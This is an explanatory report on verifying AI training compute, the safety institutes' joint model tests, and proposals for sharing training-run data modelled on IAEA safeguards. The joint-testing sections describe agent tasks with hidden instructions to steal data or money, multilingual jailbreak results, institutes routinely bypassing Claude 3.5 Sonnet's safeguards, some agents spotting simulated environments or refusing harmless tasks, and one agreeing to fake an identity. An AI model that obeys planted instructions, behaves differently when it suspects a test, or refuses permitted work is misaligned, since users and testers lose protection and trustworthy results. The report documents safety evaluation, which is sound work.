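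Shavit admits that there is no proven defense against forged training records but suggests several ways to make forgery harder. Developers could be required to start every run from verifiably random weights, which would stop them from presenting one long run as several short ones. They could also be required to log a hash of their data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger would not know every test a record had to pass. These measures would probably deter many developers, but a state with enough at stake might still take the risk. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that it may be impossible to show that a given record is the only one that fits the logged weights.

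**Chips outside the register.** By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them all. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as newer ones became faster, but accepted that they would until then limit how small a training run inspectors could detect. The scheme also excludes consumer graphics cards. Shavit argued that the slow connections between these cards make large training runs inefficient, and that governments could monitor data centers or networking equipment if this changed.

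Scientists also use AI chips for work other than training, such as climate modeling, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell these jobs from training. Some chips would have to be exempt, and the scheme could not verify what they were doing. Shavit hoped governments could persuade owners to enroll more of their chips over time.

Anyone with a trained model's weights can copy them undetectably and run them on ordinary hardware. Shavit left this problem aside, arguing that hardware controls on everyone's use of models would mean policing personal computers, which would be unacceptable. The scheme therefore focuses on the creation of the most dangerous models rather than their deployment. Shavit noted, however, that inspectors could check inference on monitored chips in a similar way, by logging the weights in memory.

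The assumption that the chips can be trusted may be the hardest to meet. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips would withstand a determined state, and warn that fixing those features could mean replacing millions of chips. Their design keeps Shavit's partial re-execution, securely logged values, trusted clusters and random checks on who holds which chips, but adds separate monitoring devices and human sources so that verification does not depend on the chips alone.

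## Agreements and joint tests between institutes, 2024 to 2025

Shavit expected that tracking the world's AI chips would take an international consortium. The safety institutes began working across borders in 2024, but their joint work was on testing finished models. The British and American institutes agreed to cooperate in April, and ten institutes and government offices formed a network in November. By July 2025 the network had carried out three joint exercises.

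### The UK-US memorandum

Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding on April 1, 2024. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
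- work together on technical safety research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information "across the breadth of their activities".

The last promise is broad, but any sharing has to comply with national laws, regulations and contracts. For example, a company's testing agreement with one institute could forbid that institute from passing its findings to the other.

The AI Security Institute says the agreement also covers shared access to models, though this is not in the published summary. Shared access would go further than a joint test of a public model, which doesn't require the developer's permission.

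The governments promised only to explore staff exchanges, but UK AISI soon announced, in its *Fourth progress report*, an office in San Francisco to work closely with the Americans and a partnership with Canada that would let the two countries' institutes second staff to each other. Donelan (2024), in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, told Parliament that the British and American institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches. The same month, according to the Atlantic Council, the European Union and the United States announced that the EU AI Office and the US institute would develop evaluation tools together.

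### The Seoul Statement and the Network

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the European Union and ten countries agreed to work toward an international network. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists steps that the countries and the EU might take, including sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks; monitoring harms and incidents; exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets; and setting up shared technical resources.

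The UK government's press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, made the leaders' agreement on sharing information sound firmer than it was. It said the work "will include sharing information about models", but the leaders had agreed only that it "may include" such sharing, "as appropriate".

The network formally began in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). It has since taken a new name that leaves out the word "safety". Its ten founding members were the Seoul signatories plus Kenya, but without Germany and Italy, which took part only through the EU. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work:

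- **Research:** studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** developing common best practices, possibly through joint tests and by sharing the results of domestic evaluations.
- **Guidance:** finding shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- **Inclusion:** giving countries at all levels of development access to information and technical tools.

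*UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the launch also brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

Shortly before the Network launched, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it had no set procedures for admitting members or making decisions, and thought it was better understood as a gathering than an organization. They also expected institutes to withhold some information. An institute might not want to reveal the architecture of a model it had tested, or its best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, because others could use these to build more powerful systems. Companies might be less willing to allow testing if they knew several governments would see the results. And some findings, such as how well a model can assist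 a cyberattack, concern national security.

### The first joint test

The US, British and Singaporean institutes ran the Network's first exercise in October and November 2024, just before the Network launched. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on three public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that at least two of these were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. The institutes accepted this because they mainly wanted to learn how to test together.

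All three ran GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark in which some questions have no answer in the text. The reading score, F1, combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

| Institute | Math problems, % correct | Reading, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (first result: 89.9) | 77.5 |
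| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first math result was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had given the model the same eight worked examples. To find out why, the three teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 points.

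The reading scores differed because the institutes had planned to prompt the model differently. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, while the American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the prompt. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. The British figure is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American figure is closer to what the model can do with a carefully refined prompt. A government that received only one of these scores, without the prompt, could easily misjudge the model.

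Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. But the institute had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, and the members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### The same questions in ten languages

The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, addressed this problem. The Network first published results in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. Every founding member except the United States appears among the participants.

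The institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all, though some languages had only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests in slightly different computing environments, to see how much the environment affected the results.

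A third AI model first judged whether each response was acceptable. Human reviewers at the institutes then judged the same responses, and their verdict overrode the model's when they disagreed. One tested model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The institutes did not disclose which model got which score. Safeguards were usually weaker outside English, by up to 10 to 15 percentage points. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one of the models responded acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points for one and 14 for the other.

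The AI judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. They disagreed most often when a model began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The AI judge accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the practical detail seemed to encourage the test.

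Even a good translation could change what a prompt tested. Canada's reviewers assessed the Cantonese responses with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse. Two institutes could therefore correctly give different marks to the same response to the same prompt.

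These figures are indicative only. Most come from a single run, and most languages had few reviewers.

### Tests of AI agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants as before, again without the United States. The United States was still in the Network, since the Australian government lists it among those at the Network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. Part of the exercise also used test code that the US institute had written.

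Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as a request to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. The tools were simulated so that mistakes could not hurt anyone.

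The institutes tested a large closed model and a smaller open one. Human reviewers passed the large model on 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, averaging about 46%. The smaller model passed 14% to 35%, averaging about 23%. These rates are well below those for the chat prompts in the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different.

An agent could fail without doing anything dangerous if it refused a harmless request or, in the third group, could not get its tools to work. Agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Some of the low scores therefore reflect incompetence, and a more capable agent might be safer or more harmful. A few agents also noticed that the environment was simulated. One agreed to generate a false identity but advised using such simulations "responsibly and ethically", so it is unclear what it would have done with real tools.

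Two AI judges did worse here than the single judge had on chat prompts. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. France tried simpler instructions for the judge, because the original ones required it to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. South Korea reran the large model at 11 levels of randomness and found no significant difference.

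UK AISI led the second part, on cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the three members that ran these tests were the EU AI Office, UK AISI and Australia. They gave two open models, labeled E and F, 40 hacking puzzles from Cybench and 79 from Intercode, both public collections. In each puzzle, the agent has to break into something to find hidden text. The three institutes first ran the same baseline to make sure their setups matched, and then each changed different settings.

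The choice of puzzles affected the results far more than any setting did. In one set of baseline runs, model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, and model F in about 57% and 8%. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, partly because the agents found simple ways around a missing tool. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made model E worse but hardly affected model F, probably because F's other settings already excluded unlikely words. Using the same temperature for both models therefore did not make their tests equivalent.

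Many attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the models' ability. One Intercode puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it in all ten attempts. Another puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of model F's failed attempts and 13% of model E's. Stronger agents could probably have worked around most of these faults, but an institute that exchanged only final scores would not have known about them.

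Chance also affected the results. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt at each puzzle would have given an unreliable result. Five attempts removed most of this uncertainty, and ten reduced it only slightly further.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release

The Network's exercises used models that were already available. In late 2024, the British and American institutes also tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released October 22) and OpenAI's o1 (released December 5). Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. They gave their initial findings to the developers before the models were released. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's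 o1 Model* describe the access only as lasting a "limited period".

Staff first ran the model on practice tasks, looked for faults that might be holding it back, adjusted the prompts and software, and then ran the full set of tests. The table gives each model's score, followed in parentheses by the best score among the older models tested for comparison.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
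| US: 40 public hacking puzzles | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: "apprentice" hacking tasks | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving other AI models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

An apprentice here means someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. In the test of improving other AI models, 0% means no improvement and 100% means equalling the best human result.

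The two institutes' hacking tests gave opposite results for Claude and o1. On the American puzzles, Claude was slightly behind the best older model and o1 was well ahead. On the British tasks, Claude was ahead and o1 was behind. The institutes used different tasks, and not many of them. The technical report on o1, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), counts only 13 tasks at apprentice level, so one task is worth almost 8 points, and the gap between 36% and 46% could easily be chance. The report also gives o1's own apprentice score as 46% in its summary but 36% in its detailed results. The clearest new finding was that o1 solved three cryptography puzzles that none of the other models could.

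Claude's score on the British apprentice tasks rose from 36% in the first report to 46% in the second, which used it as a comparison for o1. Its score on the American test of improving AI models fell from 57% to at most 49%. The institutes had first tested Claude before its release, so the model may have changed slightly. They had also tuned their original software agents to work well with Claude and later adapted them for o1.

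Only the American institute published its findings on biology; the British institute withheld its own for both models. Without extra tools, Claude did worse than human experts on most types of multiple-choice research questions. With software for analyzing DNA and protein sequences, Claude did better than the experts on questions about those sequences, and o1 nearly matched them. Other parts of the American government helped the institute test o1, including the National Security Agency on cyber capabilities and the National Institutes of Health on biology.

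The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. The American team bypassed them in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks. The British team used both public and private jailbreaks and could also routinely bypass the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn in the Claude report against taking the results as a sign that the model is safe or suitable for release. Users would have more time than the testers and would probably find better ways to use the model and bypass its safeguards. The o1 tests were also limited because OpenAI supplied an early version that often made errors when using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public model. The institutes worked around the errors but made no claims about other versions.

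Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's safety report on o1 both mention the joint testing, but OpenAI's report leaves out the results. The institutes published their own reports, so readers did not have to rely on the companies' accounts. OpenAI later described further voluntary work with both institutes, including joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse.

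### What the institutes exchanged

The agreements and tests show a fairly wide exchange of information about how to test models and how well the models performed.

| Item | Provision in the agreements | Exchange in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and software | A shared approach to evaluation | Test settings, code and evaluation software |
| Prompts and tasks | Exchange or joint creation, "as appropriate" | Translated prompts, agent tasks and simulated tools |
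| Results | Sharing "as appropriate" | Scores, output logs and reviewers' verdicts |
| Staff | UK-US exchanges to explore; UK-Canada secondments | Weekly expert meetings during the first exercise |
| Clusters | None | None reported |
| Training runs | None | None reported |

None of the Seoul Statement, the Network's mission statement and the published summary of the UK-US memorandum mentions clusters, training compute or training runs. The full memorandum might contain more, and its promise to share information across all the institutes' activities could cover compute data if an institute had any. But it gave the British institute no claim to the reports that BIS held, because those were confidential and any sharing had to comply with national law. The Seoul Statement's "information about models" could in principle include training compute, but the leaders' examples were capabilities, limitations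 and risks.

In the joint cyber exercise, the institutes recorded how many tokens each agent used while working on a puzzle. These counts measure the compute used to run a model, but they do not show how much went into training it.

The exercises were more useful for making measurements comparable. By exchanging code and logs, three institutes traced a 6.5-point disagreement to its cause within weeks. Governments that exchanged compute figures would face similar disagreements, because companies can count the same training run in different ways. These would be much harder to resolve by the same method. The institutes could freely share how they had tested a public model, but the logs of a training run belong to a developer, which may not want any government to see them, especially a foreign one.

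A test of the finished model cannot replace those logs either. If a developer reported half the chips it had used, as in the earlier example, the institutes would measure the same abilities in the model whether or not the report was accurate. A surprisingly strong result might make them doubt the report, but better training methods or data could also explain it.

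## Proposals for institutes to exchange compute data, 2024 to 2025

From September 2024, while the institutes were starting to test models together, researchers suggested what else governments might exchange. Some proposed sharing only information that institutes already held. Others, borrowing heavily from nuclear arms control, wanted governments to notify each other of large training runs and eventually to allow inspections of data centers.

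### Sharing without compute data

Adan and colleagues suggested that the Network choose work that was urgent, suited the institutes' technical skills and benefited from several institutes taking part. They picked evaluations, standards and information sharing. Under standards, they wanted agreement on what belongs in a company's safety framework, the document that sets out its precautions for increasingly capable models.

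They also listed information that institutes could share at very low risk: how a country set up its institute, which models to test and for what, software for running tests, and definitions of an AI incident. For more sensitive material, they suggested secure channels like those that the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body, helps provide for national financial intelligence units.

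*Safer together*, an article by the nonprofit The Future Society on the OECD's AI policy site, adds plans for emergencies. Institutes would agree in advance how to share data and contact each other when an AI system failed or someone breached it. They could also recognize each other's evaluations, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in ten countries. The article warns against relying too much on a partner's work, since a change of government could end the cooperation.

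It also compares three kinds of secretariat. One that rotated between members would spread influence among them but lose continuity. A permanent one in a single country would be stable but might favor its host. One at the United Nations or the OECD could have wider legitimacy but would probably act slowly. If the Network ever handled compute data, a rotating secretariat would also require each new host to secure it.

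Neither article proposes exchanging compute data. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Notice of a training run would probably not be in a category to be shared. Adan and colleagues advise companies not to give the whole Network the sensitive information they give individual institutes.

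### From the Network to an inspectorate

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats the Network as an early stage of an international agency modeled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. The agency would develop in five phases:

1. The institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
2. The Network sets up secure ways to share data and information. Belfield's example is a message that "Company X" intends to begin training on September 1.
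3. Governments agree on common safety rules at the AI summits.
4. The agency compares companies' publications with those rules and tries out remote monitoring of chips.
5. Inspectors audit the largest data centers.

Belfield pairs the agency with a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that followed the agency's rules. They would begin with a register of chips, based on reports from as few as six companies. They would also share limited, aggregated information about data centers and large cloud computing jobs.

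The plan would take a long time. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency's founding. The plan also depends on governments knowing about training runs, and American developers no longer had to report theirs after President Trump revoked Biden's order.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a way to collect the information. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute would confirm the notice before providing the chips. Like the cloud rule that the Biden administration drafted, this would provide a second source, but a developer that owns its data centers would be confirming its own notice.

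### A US-China agreement in stages

The most restrictive plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to halt progress toward AI that far surpasses humans. They accept that the political will for it does not exist, and sketch a possible path from the present:

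1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, monitor AI developments and share relevant information. They track chips and make limited declarations about them.
2. Each year they exchange confidential details of their most consequential AI systems, including what the systems can do, the hardware they run on, and the locations and capacities of data centers. They also notify each other before major training runs. Model weights and algorithms stay secret.
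3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify how chips are used.
4. The limits become binding, and the two countries bring in as many others as possible.

Later stages cover preparation for building superintelligence safely.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would pass in about 35 hours. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The size limit would therefore make a banned run on unmonitored chips impractical, but it would not stop someone from secretly doing a run that needed approval.

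Each country's authorities would have to find every cluster above the limit within its borders, including hidden ones, and move small clusters into facilities that inspectors could monitor. Other members would check, partly through their intelligence agencies, that the country had not missed or concealed any clusters. A new technical body would coordinate this work under a council on which the United States and China each held a veto.

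Safety institutes are poorly equipped to search for hidden chips, a task closer to police and intelligence work. They are better suited to the preparations that Scher and colleagues recommend, such as forming a US government team to assess models and agreeing with China on standards for testing whether a model can help with biological weapons. They could also help test verification methods in the third stage.

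The second stage would be useful even if the later ones never happened. But the countries would exchange declarations before they had a tested way of checking them, so each would have to rely on its own intelligence in the meantime.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A state that accepts IAEA safeguards legally commits to keeping its nuclear material in peaceful use, and the agency checks this independently, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*. The checks start from the state's own declarations. Its operators keep accounts of their nuclear material.

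Inspectors then visit and count items such as fuel rods or containers of uranium powder. They measure some of them and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the books list 200 containers and the inspectors find 198, the operator has to explain the difference. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals help show whether anyone has moved the material. The US Department of Energy (2021) also lists facility design checks and environmental sampling, which can detect traces of undeclared activity.

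The IAEA (2025) says it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. It reports separately on whether declared material is still in peaceful use and on whether a state has any undeclared material, which is much harder to establish. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) gives the results for 134 countries that had accepted the fullest set of inspection rules. At the end of 2022, the IAEA was satisfied on both points for 74 of them. For the other 60, it confirmed only that the declared material was still in peaceful use.

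The system also needs the state's continued consent. According to Georgia Tech, Iran announced in June 2025 that it had ended its cooperation, and it removed the agency's monitoring devices from its centrifuge halls.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Chips, like uranium, are physical objects that inspectors can count, and large clusters of them are hard to hide. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Belfield considers the chip supply chain easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because many of its steps can be done by only one to three companies, while each kind of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

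An inspector could also compare the computation an owner declares with the amount its cluster can deliver. The 20,000-chip cluster can deliver about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If its owner declared only the 90-day run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, three quarters of the capacity would be unexplained, and the inspector could ask what the owner used the chips for during the rest of the year.

Checking what chips are being used for would be difficult. Uranium also has civilian uses, but weapons need much higher enrichment than power stations do, and inspectors can measure enrichment. A chip is the same object whether it trains a forbidden model, answers customers' questions or simulates the climate. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that inspectors in a data center would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computing.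 They would need trustworthy records of the work, such as the training transcripts in Shavit's scheme.

Unlike stealing uranium, copying a model's weights leaves no gap in the accounts. Chip accounting can therefore help detect the training of a dangerous model, but it cannot show how many copies exist afterward.

Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by "breakout time", an estimate of how long a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* notes that nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. The training compute needed for a given level of ability also falls by two-thirds each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, so an agency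 would have to keep lowering its thresholds and monitoring smaller clusters.

Some critics reject the IAEA comparison. They argue that AI is intangible, that states do not agree on its dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that training is very tangible, that tests of models will supply evidence about the dangers, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favorable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) supports the last reply. It finds no known major failures in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, though weaker predecessors failed significantly. The paper therefore expresses "qualified optimism" about AI, but only for development that needs a great deal of compute. That limit seems about right, since the similarities between the nuclear and AI cases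 all concern hardware.

### The 1988 experiment

Rivals can develop verification methods before they agree to be bound by them. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but disagreements over verification held up ratification for years. In December 1987, they decided to try out verification methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment.

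The plan was to explode one nuclear device at each country's test site, with both sides measuring the yield. The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The United States favored CORRTEX, which estimates the yield from the shock wave in the surrounding ground. In a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the government said it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX for routine use. The treaty was ready for ratification in 1990.

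According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, this was the first time that scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had worked together. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the personal contact mattered more than the measuring procedures.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the experiment as a precedent. They conclude that verification methods may be one of the safer subjects for joint AI research, but warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in anything the two sides build together.

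An AI version might use a small training run of a public model. Two governments could run it on a cluster that both had examined, estimate the compute separately and compare their estimates with the true total. The institutes' joint tests were somewhat similar, but the participants were all on friendly terms and none was measuring compute.

The precedent is imperfect. The experiment took place during a thaw in relations under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the two countries had already agreed on the number they wanted to verify. The United States and China have no agreed limit on training compute. Both sides can also measure the signal from an explosion themselves, whereas the owner of a training run holds most of the evidence of it.

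### Three levels of sharing: an illustration

In a hypothetical case, a developer tells its home institute that it has begun a 90-day training run on 40,000 chips, which should use about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The institute could choose among three levels of sharing with its foreign partners.

| Level | What a partner learns | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate figure | One run above 10^26 FLOP is under way in the country | Little if the country has many large developers; one company's plans if it has only one |
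| Confidential notice | The developer's name, the start date, the planned compute and the likely end date | The company's schedule and a rough idea of its costs, if the notice leaks |
| Access for checking | Whether the chips, records and reported compute agree | The site and its layout, and possibly code or weights |

The aggregate figure would help partners follow the general pace of AI development, but they could not use it to identify which model to prepare for. It may also reveal information about individual companies, because it would cover so few. The US government estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds, and most countries have far fewer. An institute could reduce this risk by publishing the figure late or combining it with those of several other countries.

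A confidential notice would give a partner about three months to prepare tests, find specialists and ask the developer for access. That would improve on the "limited period" that the British and American institutes had with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. But the home institute would probably need the developer's permission to send the notice, because the information came from a voluntary arrangement.

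Neither the figure nor the notice would protect a partner from a false report, such as one that left out half the chips. Only checkers with access could detect a false report, and they could limit what they disclosed to whether the declared total was consistent with what they found.

A notice is probably the most useful of the three for institutes that mainly test models, and a leak would do moderate harm. Checking costs much more, but becomes worthwhile when governments have agreed on a limit and one of them has a reason to cheat. However, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that rivals could rely on checks of total training compute alone.

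### Objections from companies and governments

Companies have opposed inspections before. In the 1990s, the US drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. To address this concern, Belfield proposes inspecting only the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring.

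Inspecting data with software may reveal less than a human visitor would see. Lawfare describes a demonstration by UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined in which the parties could inspect a program and then run it on data that they kept private from each other. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry's general technical figures. This is a good argument for sharing aggregate figures, but a weaker one for sharing the date and size of one company's next training run, which its rivals probably do not know.

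Sharing also creates more copies that could be stolen. If one government sent a notice to nine others, the information would be only as safe as it was with the least secure of the ten. Adan and colleagues would require strong cybersecurity from the Network's core members and keep the most sensitive work among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. A legal duty of confidentiality would also help. The IAEA's statute, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. None of these measures would reliably keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. The best protection is to send less information. A notice could leave out the site's location, which a partner does not need to plan a test.

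Most institutes have no regulatory powers, so they cannot demand the data. The Network has even less influence over companies, which probably cooperate with the British and American governments partly because they have operations in those countries. A regulator could collect the data instead and ask the institute for technical advice. In Belfield's plan, the incentive would be access to chips, which governments control through export rules. That would be a strong incentive, but institutes could not carry out such a trade policy themselves.

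If an institute passes on what a company tells it, the company might tell it less next time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes information sharing, which rests on a continuing relationship, from incident reporting, which is usually a legal duty. Having one office do both could damage the relationship, so there is a case for sending compute reports to a regulator and leaving the institute to test models. The drawback, as under Biden's order, is that the testers might never see the reports. Companies would also gain something from an exchange. Belfield expects them to prefer giving information once to giving it in slightly different forms to a dozen governments.

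China is the hardest case, because it is a leading developer of AI and does not belong to the Network. An exchange among allies would leave out the country whose training runs most worry the US government. Adan and colleagues suggested making China an associate member, with access to some shared resources but no vote, or inviting individual scientists and bodies such as the Shanghai AI Lab as observers. Belfield thought it more likely that US allies would form an agency without China, given the general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to the chip export controls, and Western fears of espionage.

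Scher and colleagues take the opposite approach and start with the United States and China, arguing that no halt could work without them. The same reasoning applies to more modest aims. A British notice to Canada might help Canadian testers, but it would do nothing to ease a race between the United States and China. Those two governments are also the least likely to trust each other with details of a particular run, so they would probably have to begin with aggregate figures or a joint experiment on a model that neither minded revealing.

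## From safety to security in the institutes and their network, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names and gave national security more weight. The Network then dropped the word from its name too, and made the science of measurement its main work. Belfield had expected it to grow into an inspection agency instead.

### The new names of 2025

The British institute became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work would not change, but the government narrowed the institute's priorities. It asked the institute to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as AI helping people with weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and set up a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. It also ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech.

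UK AISI kept its original tasks and its place inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when its name changed, and it gained no legal power over companies. It still studies what most people would call safety questions, such as whether a model can copy itself.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, whose mission, Wählisch notes, gives more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. CAISI must also guard against burdensome foreign regulation, a duty that is in tension with its membership of a network that includes the EU AI Office.

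CAISI stayed inside NIST and continued to work with companies by agreement. A post on its research blog, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman), describes NIST's aim as better measurements for the American companies and consumers who develop and use AI. CAISI remains small for the number of duties it has.

CAISI's second renaming, in October 2026, seems to have changed little except the name. On September 29, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, 央广网.

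The Network met in Vancouver in July 2025, a month after the Commerce Department created CAISI. The Australian government lists nine of the ten members as present, including the United States but not Kenya. Besides the third joint testing exercise, members published a research agenda, led by Australia and Canada, on the risks of AI-generated content. They also agreed to keep working together on safety research although their national approaches were diverging, according to MLex's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*.

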